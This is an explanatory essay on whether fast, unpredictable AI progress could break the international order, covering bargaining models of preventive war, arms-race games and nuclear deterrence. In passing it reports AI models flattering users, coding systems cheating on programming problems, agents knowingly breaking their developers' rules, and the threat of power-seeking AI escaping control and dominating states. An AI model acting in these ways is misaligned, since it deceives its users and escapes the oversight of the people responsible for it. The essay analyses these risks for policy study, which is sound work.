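# Could unpredictable AI progress break the international political order, and how can leaders plan for it?

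## What the claim says, and what deep uncertainty means

International political order is the settled rules, institutions and balances of power by which states coexist and limit war. No world government enforces it. It has failed several times, usually in a great war, and the victors have then rebuilt it. Some scholars, officials and AI developers argue that artificial intelligence could cause the next failure, because it may change the power of states faster than they can adjust and in ways that nobody can foresee. Others expect the order to survive because of nuclear weapons and because armies and firms adopt new tools slowly. Leaders have to plan without knowing who is right. Economists and policy analysts were studying this kind of problem long before modern AI.

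### Order without a ruler

The claim about AI concerns international order, which consists of the rules and settled expectations between states. *Crisis of the Old Order* (2011), by the political scientist John Ikenberry, summarises Hedley Bull's distinction between this and a wider world order that takes in all peoples and all the relations among them. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull uses "anarchy" to mean the absence of a ruler over states, which is compatible with a good deal of regularity. States recognise one another's borders, exchange ambassadors, keep most of their treaties and put some limits on violence, since each wants to survive as an independent state.

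Scholars disagree about what holds such an order up. Robert Gilpin thought it was power, and in *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (1988) he traced the idea to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. In his account, a hierarchy among the great states determines who holds which territory, who has influence where, and on what terms everyone trades. Economic and technological change strengthens some states more than others, while prestige and territory still reflect the old hierarchy. The mismatch grows until a minor crisis can set off a war over who leads the system. Gilpin called this a hegemonic war and counted three in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation.

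In Greece the new sources of power were ships, trade, money and city walls. Athens reorganised itself to exploit them. Sparta, an agricultural society that lived in fear of a slave revolt, would not or could not do the same. Athens therefore gained power relative to Sparta, even though the innovations were in principle open to both.

Gilpin claimed less for the theory than his followers sometimes do. He argued that an unstable distribution of power is necessary but not sufficient to cause a hegemonic war, and that the theory cannot forecast when such a war will come or who will start it. He also thought that mutual nuclear deterrence had become a new basis for order. He believed that it depended on deliberate policy, and that each superpower still feared the other would make a technological breakthrough and exploit it.

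*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) puts more weight on rules and institutions. In its account, a state that wins a great war suddenly has much more power than the others, and it can dominate them, withdraw, or use its temporary advantage to build an order that they accept. To win their acceptance, it has to limit its own freedom to act, so that weaker states need not fear what it will do next. Good institutions "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution does when it lets the loser of an election compete in the next one. The United States built such institutions between 1944 and 1951, including the United Nations and NATO. They outlived the Soviet Union, although many observers had expected them to break up once the common enemy was gone. Their survival is evidence for Ikenberry's view, but the shift of power in 1991 favoured the state that was already strongest, and the rise of a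 challenger would be a harder test.

Applying Gilpin's account to AI means asking how far AI changes the distribution of power, and applying Ikenberry's means also asking whether any institution could still limit what the winner takes. A decisive lead in AI would resemble the postwar windfall Ikenberry describes, except that it would come without a war, and so without the peace conference at which states have usually written new rules.

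### Four kinds of breakdown

By Ikenberry's definition, an international order is in trouble when states begin to dispute its settled rules or the forces that sustain it stop working. In the debate about AI, "breakdown" covers four outcomes, and writers who warn of it often mean only one.

The plainest form of breakdown is great-power war, which Ikenberry calls perhaps the ultimate sign that an order has failed. Shared rules can also collapse without a large war, if states stop treating borders, treaties and diplomatic promises as binding. A third form is domination, in which one state, one company, or an AI system that has escaped its makers' control can dictate to everyone else. Domination counts as breakdown because an actor that nobody could check would end the coexistence of independent states, which Bull and Ikenberry set out to explain. Empires can still be orderly, and *Crisis of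 the Old Order* lists command by a leading state as one of the ways to stabilise an order, alongside a balance of power and consent to common rules, and most real orders mix them. Finally, states may keep their borders and ministers but lose the ability to govern, because nobody carries out officials' orders.

A bad decade for diplomacy is none of these. Ikenberry, writing after allies had quarreled over the invasion of Iraq and after the 2008 financial crisis and a global recession, judged that states disagreed about who should lead and on what terms, but still wanted an open order with rules. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) go further in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They write of the demise of the post-Cold War order, in which trade and openness were supposed to restrain rivalry, and describe states trying to depend less on one another. If they are right, one version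 of international order has ended, yet the great powers are not at war with each other and no single actor rules the rest.

Still, the line between a bad decade and a breakdown of the international order is blurred. Gilpin thought that the settlement of 1919 failed because it did not reflect the real balance of power, and that this failure laid the foundation for the Second World War. A diplomat in the early 1930s could have mistaken an early stage of breakdown for a bad decade.

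### The claim as a chain

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers define both terms in different ways, so some disagreements about when AGI will arrive are really about which tasks count.

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available systems come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China is the nearest rival, and its developers make the best models that anyone can download and run, though these trail the American leaders by some months. Leading systems now work as agents, carrying out long tasks step by step with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Computing power explains much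 of the ranking. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, observes that the first groups to reach important thresholds have been those that spent enormously on computing power, although better algorithms have also brought very fast progress.

The claim is that AI could break the international order because it advances fast, at a pace and in forms that nobody can predict. Power and threats would then shift before institutions could adapt.

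The OpenAI paper gives a hypothetical example in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a nuclear deterrent depends on their being hard to find. Before the last of the twelve first deployed, sensing science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service. The factor of ten is an assumption chosen to show what is at stake, but even a factor of three or four would leave planning cycles far too slow for the pace of discovery.

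Pruet and colleagues distinguish AI that improves gradually as developers add resources from AI that improves in abrupt jumps. They place "spiky" AI between the two, meaning AI that is extraordinary in a few narrow fields, such as cyberattack, and ordinary elsewhere. None of the senior national security figures they interviewed felt confident predicting what would come. They warn that, given this uncertainty, a state that fears a rival will soon gain an advantage may find preventive war attractive, since fighting now would avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position.

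The conclusion follows only if every step holds. States could prepare if AI advanced fast but predictably, and institutions would have time to adapt if armies and ministries took decades to absorb it. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, told the OpenAI interviewers that the military effect of AI depends mostly on assimilation and less on the technology. Ahmed and Chorev doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance, since a leading power would still depend on foreign resources and partners and would have to get its own society through the transition. The OpenAI paper describes the worry but doesn't show that the order will fail. It gives no dates or probabilities, and its interviews are evidence of what experienced people fear.

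An earlier version of this reasoning comes from the study of developing countries. In *Political Order in Changing Societies*, Huntington (1968) asked why so many newly independent states were sliding into coups and insurgencies when American officials had expected economic growth to calm them. He cites US Defense Department figures of 34 military conflicts under way in 1958 and 57 in 1965. He argued that cities, schools, factories and mass media drew new groups into politics quickly, while the parties, legislatures and bureaucracies that might have handled their demands developed slowly. He wrote that the primary problem of politics was "the lag in the development of political institutions behind social and economic change", and that in many of these countries governments did not govern.

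Huntington's argument has a mixed record. In a 2006 foreword, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama credited him with explaining cases such as the Iranian revolution of 1978, where the state had modernised the country faster than its political institutions could handle. Fukuyama also noted that disorder had declined across large areas after 1968, which suggests that institutions can catch up. And Huntington had classed the Soviet Union with Britain and the United States as a state with strong institutions, but it later collapsed. His cases concern order inside states, so they bear directly on the fear that AI could leave governments unable to govern, but they apply to relations between states only by analogy.

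### From risk to deep uncertainty

The word "unpredictable" covers several conditions, and each calls for a different kind of planning. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction, using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and keeping the word "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Some risks can be calculated directly, such as the chance of rolling a six on a fair die. Others have to be measured from records. An insurer cannot calculate from first principles whether a particular house will burn down, but it can use records of many houses to find the proportion that do, and spread the loss among the owners. A champagne maker likewise treats burst bottles as a steady cost of the business.

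Knight's example of unmeasurable uncertainty is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer forms an estimate and a view of how far to trust it, but the decision is so particular that there is no useful record of similar cases to base either on. Knight admitted that the boundary between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty is a matter of degree, because one can always find some loosely similar cases. His distinction therefore doesn't rule out putting probabilities on the future of AI.

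Deep uncertainty is a later and broader idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for policy problems that stretch over decades. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how probable its outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. For example, a couple deciding whether to move abroad to be near an ill, ageing parent may disagree about how the illness will progress, how likely a crisis is, and whether being close is worth a lost career. Better medical statistics would help settle the first two disagreements but not the third.

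This definition of deep uncertainty covers disagreement as well as the ignorance Knight described. Two advisers may each be confident in a precise but different probability, and the minister who has to choose between them is still deeply uncertain. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, argues that prediction fails where governments most need it, in complex systems with many possible choices, where information is short or experts dispute what the data mean. This explains the interest in methods that compare strategies across many futures without requiring people to agree on a forecast first.

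Analysts also grade uncertainty by depth. Warren Walker, Vincent Marchau and Jan Kwakkel use a scale with five levels between certainty and total ignorance. *Deep Uncertainty*, by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, separates uncertainty that probabilities can handle from uncertainty that they cannot, such as doubt about the structure of a model. It quotes an earlier analyst's remark that random variation is "among the least of our worries".

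| Level | What the planner knows | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough to plan on | How long a familiar commute will take |
| 2 | Several futures, with probabilities | Whether an insured house will burn this year |
| 3 | Several futures, in order of likelihood but without numbers | Which of four friends will arrive last at dinner |
| 4 | Many plausible futures, in no defensible order | What work a newborn child will do at forty |
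| 5 | Only that something unknown is coming | Which future invention will most change that child's life |

Deep uncertainty covers levels 4 and 5. Questions about AI fall at different levels. Pruet and colleagues think that technology and economics constrain the growth of computing power enough for analysts to estimate it at least roughly, so it belongs near the top of the table. They report that experts are too divided on how much AI will speed up military science for any quantitative estimate to be possible yet, so that question belongs much lower. Discoveries of a kind nobody is looking for belong at the bottom. Their past examples include the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the quantum algorithms that threaten encryption, and they leave open whether AI will produce more such discoveries.

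## The view that fast AI progress could break the order

People who think AI could break the international order usually start from the pace of discovery. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that if developers keep scaling up AI and nobody agrees to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). They expect the tenfold speed-up that Pruet and colleagues had only assumed.

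The forecast depends on feedback loops. AI already helps engineers build better AI, which can then help them more. Similar loops can run through chip design and chip manufacturing, and each improvement attracts more investment. If the loops are strong enough, progress would keep accelerating, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think that coding agents, on which AI engineers now depend, may be an early stage of one. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. These answers are informed opinion about research, and Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that factories and ministries might not keep up with the new ideas.

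Fast progress could also make the world more peaceful. Growth might ease scarcity, and AI might help inspectors monitor arms agreements or help leaders avoid misjudging one another. Rendall and colleagues expect a worse outcome if the United States and China race to build superintelligence, and they name three dangers. A state that races may be overtaken, since at most one side can win. The race may trigger a war. People may also lose control of the AI, which would then dominate every state, including the one that built it. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new.

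Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND drew up a broader list in 2025. The political scientist James Fearon quotes it in a collection of essays, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Mitre and Predd name five problems that AGI could create for national security:

1. It could give the first state to build it a decisive "wonder weapon".
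2. It could shift the global balance of power more generally.
3. It could let people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction.
4. It could produce artificial agents that threaten security by themselves.
5. It could make relations between armed states less stable.

The third problem could arise without a race between states. If small groups could kill on a scale that only armies can today, governments might lose the ability to protect their citizens, and with it much of their ability to govern.

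### Why a rising state cannot buy peace

War between great powers needs explaining because it destroys much of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose a state would win a disputed territory with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the territory's value. War is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to that state and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to its opponent. The opponent can offer 0.48 and keep 0.52, gaining the 0.2 that war would have destroyed.

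Fearon found two main reasons why states might still fight. First, they hide their strength and bluff about it. Second, a side that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later. This second reason, called the commitment problem, arises from a power shift, meaning a change in what each side could win by fighting.

In Powell's account, a state that is weak today but rising wants to avoid war, so it must offer its stronger rival as much as the rival could win by fighting now. It cannot hand over all of that at once, so it has to promise some of it for later. Once it is strong, it has every reason to break the promise. The rival foresees this and attacks while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if neither side is greedy or mistaken about the other, because no authority above them can enforce the deal.

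A small example shows why the speed of the shift matters. Suppose there is a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and a state that wins a war today gets both. The declining state would win today with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce its gains by 0.1, so war now is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it. Under peace, the rising state can give it at most all of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising state will concede only what the declining state could then get by fighting, which is its new chance of winning minus 0.1.

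| What the declining state expects | War now | Peace at best | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its chance falls to 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | Peace |
| Its chance falls to 0.1 | 1.3 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 | War |
| 25% chance of the steep fall, otherwise the mild one | 1.3 | 1.3 | Evenly balanced |
| 50% chance of the steep fall, otherwise the mild one | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| Its chance falls to 0.1, but war costs 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

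In the second row, both states would do better with a deal than with a war. Suppose war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.1, so that fighting today is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. If it gave the declining state all of today's prize and 0.4 of tomorrow's, the declining state would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the rising state would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But by tomorrow the declining state would gain nothing by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over the 0.4.

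The third and fourth rows add unpredictability. The declining state goes to war if it puts the chance of the steep fall above 25%, so it may attack even when it thinks the steep fall probably won't happen.

The result assumes that both sides know today's odds and care only about expected gains, and that war is decisive and its winner keeps the prize. It also assumes that the rising state cannot borrow against the future to offer more than 1 today, and that it will concede only the bare minimum tomorrow. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would remove the problem.

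The result also depends on the numbers chosen. If the declining state had less than a 55% chance of winning today, it would not attack even if it expected the steep fall. But two periods may be too few. If the prize lasted for ten periods, even the mild fall would lead to war, since fighting now would be worth 6.9 and peace at most 5.4.

The result no longer holds if the cost of war is high enough. In the two-period example, any cost above 0.4 preserves peace even under the steep fall, because the declining state would rather concede the second period's prize than fight for it. Above 1.4, it would rather give up both prizes than fight. Defenders of deterrence rely on this argument, since a nuclear war would probably cost far more than any prize is worth.

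Another weakness, according to Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), is that the theory leaves unclear how fighting solves the commitment problem unless it destroys one side. This objection has some force for AI, because bombing a rival's data centres would leave it with its engineers and their knowledge, and the attacker might gain only a few years. A strike that only delayed the rival would be worth less than the lasting victory assumed in the example.

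Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. One is a first-strike advantage, where a state must either attack or risk letting its opponent attack first. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust one. AI that made surprise cyberattacks crippling would put states in a similar position. The other is a dispute over something that affects future power, such as Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Disputes over advanced chips are like this today, because a state that concedes faces a stronger rival in the next negotiation.

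### Gradual and abrupt progress

Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI without putting numbers on it. They imagine two nations, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or accept an agreement that keeps the two roughly level. The other nation can try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. If AI improves gradually, the nation behind loses by attacking and can tolerate the result if it waits. If an abrupt jump gives the leader a decisive advantage, waiting may leave the other nation worse off than attacking would. These cases correspond to the mild and steep falls in the example. Pruet and colleagues add that a nation is less likely to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

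Smooth growth in computing power could still produce an abrupt advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe military moves, such as reorganising supply lines, that look good for several steps and turn out badly only later. The advantage appears once one side's AI can reliably plan far enough ahead to foresee the bad outcome and the other's cannot, because that side can then set traps its opponent cannot see. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, analysts who track computing power could miss the moment when a lead starts to matter.

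Root (2026) models the AI race between the United States and China as a series of games in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Both sides end up doing so, even though cooperation would leave both better off and give the highest economic growth. He then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play often helps cooperation because a cheat can expect punishment later, but Fearon had already pointed out that this fails when one betrayal can eliminate the victim.

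The prospects improve when Root includes risks that build up for both countries, such as AI misuse or systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Those shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence as a different game, a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it can rely on the other to do the same. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also count against racing, because if both hold, a rival has strong reasons to stop the leader by force. They add that a race would raise the risk of losing control of AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

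Which game fits depends on whether winning alone is worth more to a state than shared restraint. If the winner is likely to lose control of its AI, winning is worth little, and the trust dilemma fits better. The prisoner's dilemma fits better if control is easy, but how hard control will be can't be determined from game theory.

### Would anyone strike?

Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. A leader who doesn't expect the steep fall has no reason to attack. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

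They counter these doubts with the example of the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept the prospect of its rival gaining a decisive advantage. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. A war could also begin over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status is already disputed.

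Peace is fragile if it depends on leaders' disbelief. In the worked example, a leader whose belief in the steep fall rose from 10% to 30% would switch from peace to war, even though neither army had changed. A single impressive demonstration of AI might be enough to shift the leader's belief that far.

### Less time to decide, and less to count

War could also begin without anyone deciding it was worthwhile. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the RAND collection, warns of a "flash war", similar to the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Automated systems on each side would react to the other's moves at machine speed, and the fighting could escalate before leaders understood what was happening. In past crises, leaders had at least a little time to talk. Brundage sees no public evidence that governments have done much to prepare their hotlines and other channels for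 this danger.

Nuclear weapons raise the same worry. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would do so, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision. A weak state that feared losing its ability to retaliate might want to automate. The danger therefore grows with the power shift, even if no leader wants a preventive war.

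AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missiles and aircraft, which inspectors can count. Tests of AI are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is stronger. Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows how such a disagreement can lead to fighting. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but it could not prove this to the Russians without giving away its plans. The Russians kept refusing to compromise because they thought Japan would not dare to attack.

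The same difficulty could be worse with AI. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre, where an outsider would see almost nothing. A state could then gain a large advantage without the test flights and new factories that usually alert its rivals. AI might also uncover those rivals' technical secrets without spying. British government cryptographers discovered public-key encryption and kept it secret for years before others described it openly. A capable enough AI might rediscover such secrets quickly.

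When AI progress is hidden, a frightened state struggles to find reassurance. This creates a severe security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. A government may build data centres for medicine and commerce, but a rival cannot easily tell what else they are for. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can do. On this view, an impossible wonder weapon could still cause a war if enough people in one government believed that a rival was about to build it.

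### Cutting corners and losing control

More broadly, Brundage argues that competition makes developers careless. He predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Companies trying to be the first to build such systems have reasons to skimp on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had written policies under which they might relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers usually had only days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

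A kinder explanation is that the companies had become better at testing. Brundage replies that, if so, they should have fixed more of the obvious faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and coding systems from Anthropic and others cheated on programming problems. Security was also weak, and RAND experts judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers.

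Rendall and colleagues note that espionage might make any lead in AI short-lived, which would reduce the shift in power. But whoever steals a system may use it more recklessly than its makers would have.

The evidence on corner-cutting comes from commercial companies, and armed forces may behave differently. Brundage accepts that procurement rules, aversion to risk and a preference for human control could slow them down. He expects competition to weaken this caution as the disadvantages of delay grow.

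Carelessness matters more if AI is hard to control. Training rewards a system for what it does, and developers can see little of why it does it. Many goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but very different behaviour elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues add that more power and resources would help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them whatever its ultimate goal. They cite reports from the summer of 2026 on AI agents that knowingly broke their developers' rules.

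A race would leave less time to solve these problems and would discourage the two countries from working on them together. It could also lead officials to accept greater risks. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. If several countries reason this way, the least cautious one sets the level of risk for everyone.

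Some people argue the opposite, that the United States should race because AI is dangerous. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy American lead would allow time for safety work at the critical moment. This works only if China does not attack while it is falling behind and Washington uses its lead for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either condition will hold. A lead also provides little extra time if hackers can steal the system.

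Researchers still disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that there was none. Rendall and colleagues argue that the stakes justify precautions even for people who think the fears are probably unfounded.

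They also doubt that an all-out race has begun. China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They fear that American talk of a race will start one. The commitment problem could arise even without a race, because a country that pulled ahead for purely commercial reasons still could not guarantee how it would use its new strength.

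## The view that nuclear deterrence and slow adoption will hold

In the bargaining example above, peace survived when war was destructive enough. Nuclear weapons may already have made war between great powers that destructive. James Fearon, whose work on bargaining underlies much of the worry about power shifts, thinks they have, and that AI will not change that. He argues this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution* (2025), an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He uses "AGI" to mean anything from today's systems to superintelligence, because he wants the argument to hold across that range.

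### From wrestling match to auction

Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, attributes the nuclear revolution more to a state's ability to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army than to the size of the explosions, which people usually emphasize. His main example is North Korea. It has less than half the population of South Korea, 7% of that of the United States and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been close to helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today it can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, has not been able to make it stop building its own.

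A second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, protects North Korea. A rival's wealth matters much less to a state that has this capability. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries have little power to coerce it on matters it cares about. An AI boom that tripled the American economy would add to an advantage that already gives the United States little power to coerce North Korea on such matters.

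Nuclear states still have conflicts, but in Fearon's account nuclear weapons turn these from a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side wins, into an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war, and that the stronger side values a disputed territory at 2 while the weaker side values it at 10. The stronger side will accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 2%, and the weaker side up to about 10%, so the weaker side can outbid it regardless of how many tanks or factories each has.

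The auction can still end in disaster, especially when both sides care intensely about the outcome, as they did over Berlin and Cuba and may over Taiwan. Deterrence also protects only some states and some interests. Fearon accepts that AI could help an army seize marginal territory from a country with nuclear weapons, or land from a country without them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh. Better missile targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI will favour defenders overall, since attackers have to expose themselves when they cross ground. But most states have no nuclear weapons, so the shared rule against taking territory by force could collapse even if no nuclear power ever lost a city.

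### What AI would have to achieve

A state could escape the auction only if AI gave it either the ability to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon complains that debates about this easily stall because one side can always imagine a cleverer AI. If AI could do anything that physics allows, discussing defences would be pointless. Racing to build it would make no sense either, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with such power. He therefore asks what a superintelligence could not do, or would struggle to do.

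Some limits on what AI can do come from physics, which rules out faster-than-light travel no matter how intelligent the inventor is, and others come from missing information. If a general privately flips a coin to choose between two lines of attack, no AI can know the choice before the order goes out. The coin obeys physical laws, but the AI lacks the measurements it would need to apply them. Wars and weather are hard to predict for the same reason, and the difficulty grows as one looks further ahead because the effects of small, unobserved interactions compound.

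A country also cannot rehearse a first strike. Engineers can improve an air traffic system because planes fly every day, but an attack on a rival's whole nuclear force would happen only once. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on many assumptions about hidden forces, and the country would have no good way to tell whether the forecast was accurate or badly misleading.

The attacker would need near-certain success against each weapon to be confident of destroying them all. As a rough calculation, suppose it must destroy 10 submarines and 100 truck-mounted missiles, with a 99% chance of success against each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 33% chance of destroying them all. At 99.9% each, it has a 90% chance, which still leaves one chance in ten of retaliation. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice the chances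 would not be independent, because one wrong assumption about how submarines sound could make the attacker miss all of them, and it would learn of the mistake only after attacking.

The defender can make the attacker's odds worse. The table combines Fearon's suggestions for doing this with those that Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave to 80,000 Hours.

| The attacker's task | How AI might help | What the defender can do |
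|---|---|---|
| Find and sink every missile submarine | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data; guide underwater drones | Jam sensors, broadcast recorded submarine noise, patrol close to home |
| Find every truck-mounted missile | Pick launchers out of satellite images and narrow the search | Cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive faster, disable satellites |
| Cut leaders off from their forces | Discover flaws in military software | Disconnect key networks, use printed codes, give submarine captains sealed orders |
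| Stop the missiles that survive | Tell warheads from decoys; design cheaper interceptors | Add decoys, use missiles that change course, deliver bombs by sea or smuggle them in |

Many of these countermeasures are cheap and use old technology, so a state can adopt them without matching its rival's AI. Russia has already reacted to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel long distances. One of Fearon's colleagues observes that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

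Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In Fearon's summary, Geist argues that the sensor fusion needed for a disarming strike, which means combining data from many sensors, may be too complex for any computer, even a quantum one, and that defenders can make it as hard as they like by adding decoys. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Proofs that a problem is intractable usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and engineers often manage with approximations. But an attacker who has to find every submarine has less room to approximate than most engineers do.

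Geist also thinks AI could help the side that is hiding by improving military deception and acting as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. AI that makes fakes more convincing would offset at least some of the gains from AI that spots them.

### Could AI make the oceans transparent?

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find. Seawater blocks radar, the ocean is enormous and noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined technologies that might make them easier to find, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI improves detection, by processing data from passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise. The improvement is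 gradual, and he thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) likewise expects that hunting American missile submarines would be enormously expensive, with a very uncertain outcome.

Asia Times, however, reports a forecast that AI-assisted detection could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that such a system could cut enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal point out that such detection would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data on the submarines' signatures.

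How long a forecast about submarine safety holds depends on how fast research moves. Pruet and colleagues imagined a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing research. At that rate, twenty years of research would take two, and a finding that submarines are safe for twenty years would be much less comforting. But militaries would still have to turn a discovery about sensing into equipment and deploy it across tens of millions of square miles, including waters where the other side could sabotage it. AI might also speed up work on quieter submarines, if the defender has access to that AI.

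### The argument from cheap engineering

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, challenges Fearon on cost, arguing that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the intellectual work in aerospace engineering and cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. The leading country could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to look for submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles would need smaller warheads, and Pimpale estimates that a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders more willing to consider one.

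He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to counter it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage.

That reversal would require the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, but Pimpale predicts a tenfold fall. That would bring it down to $1 million, the same as the missile. A much richer country might accept equal costs, but its rival could respond with decoys, which cost far less than real missiles.

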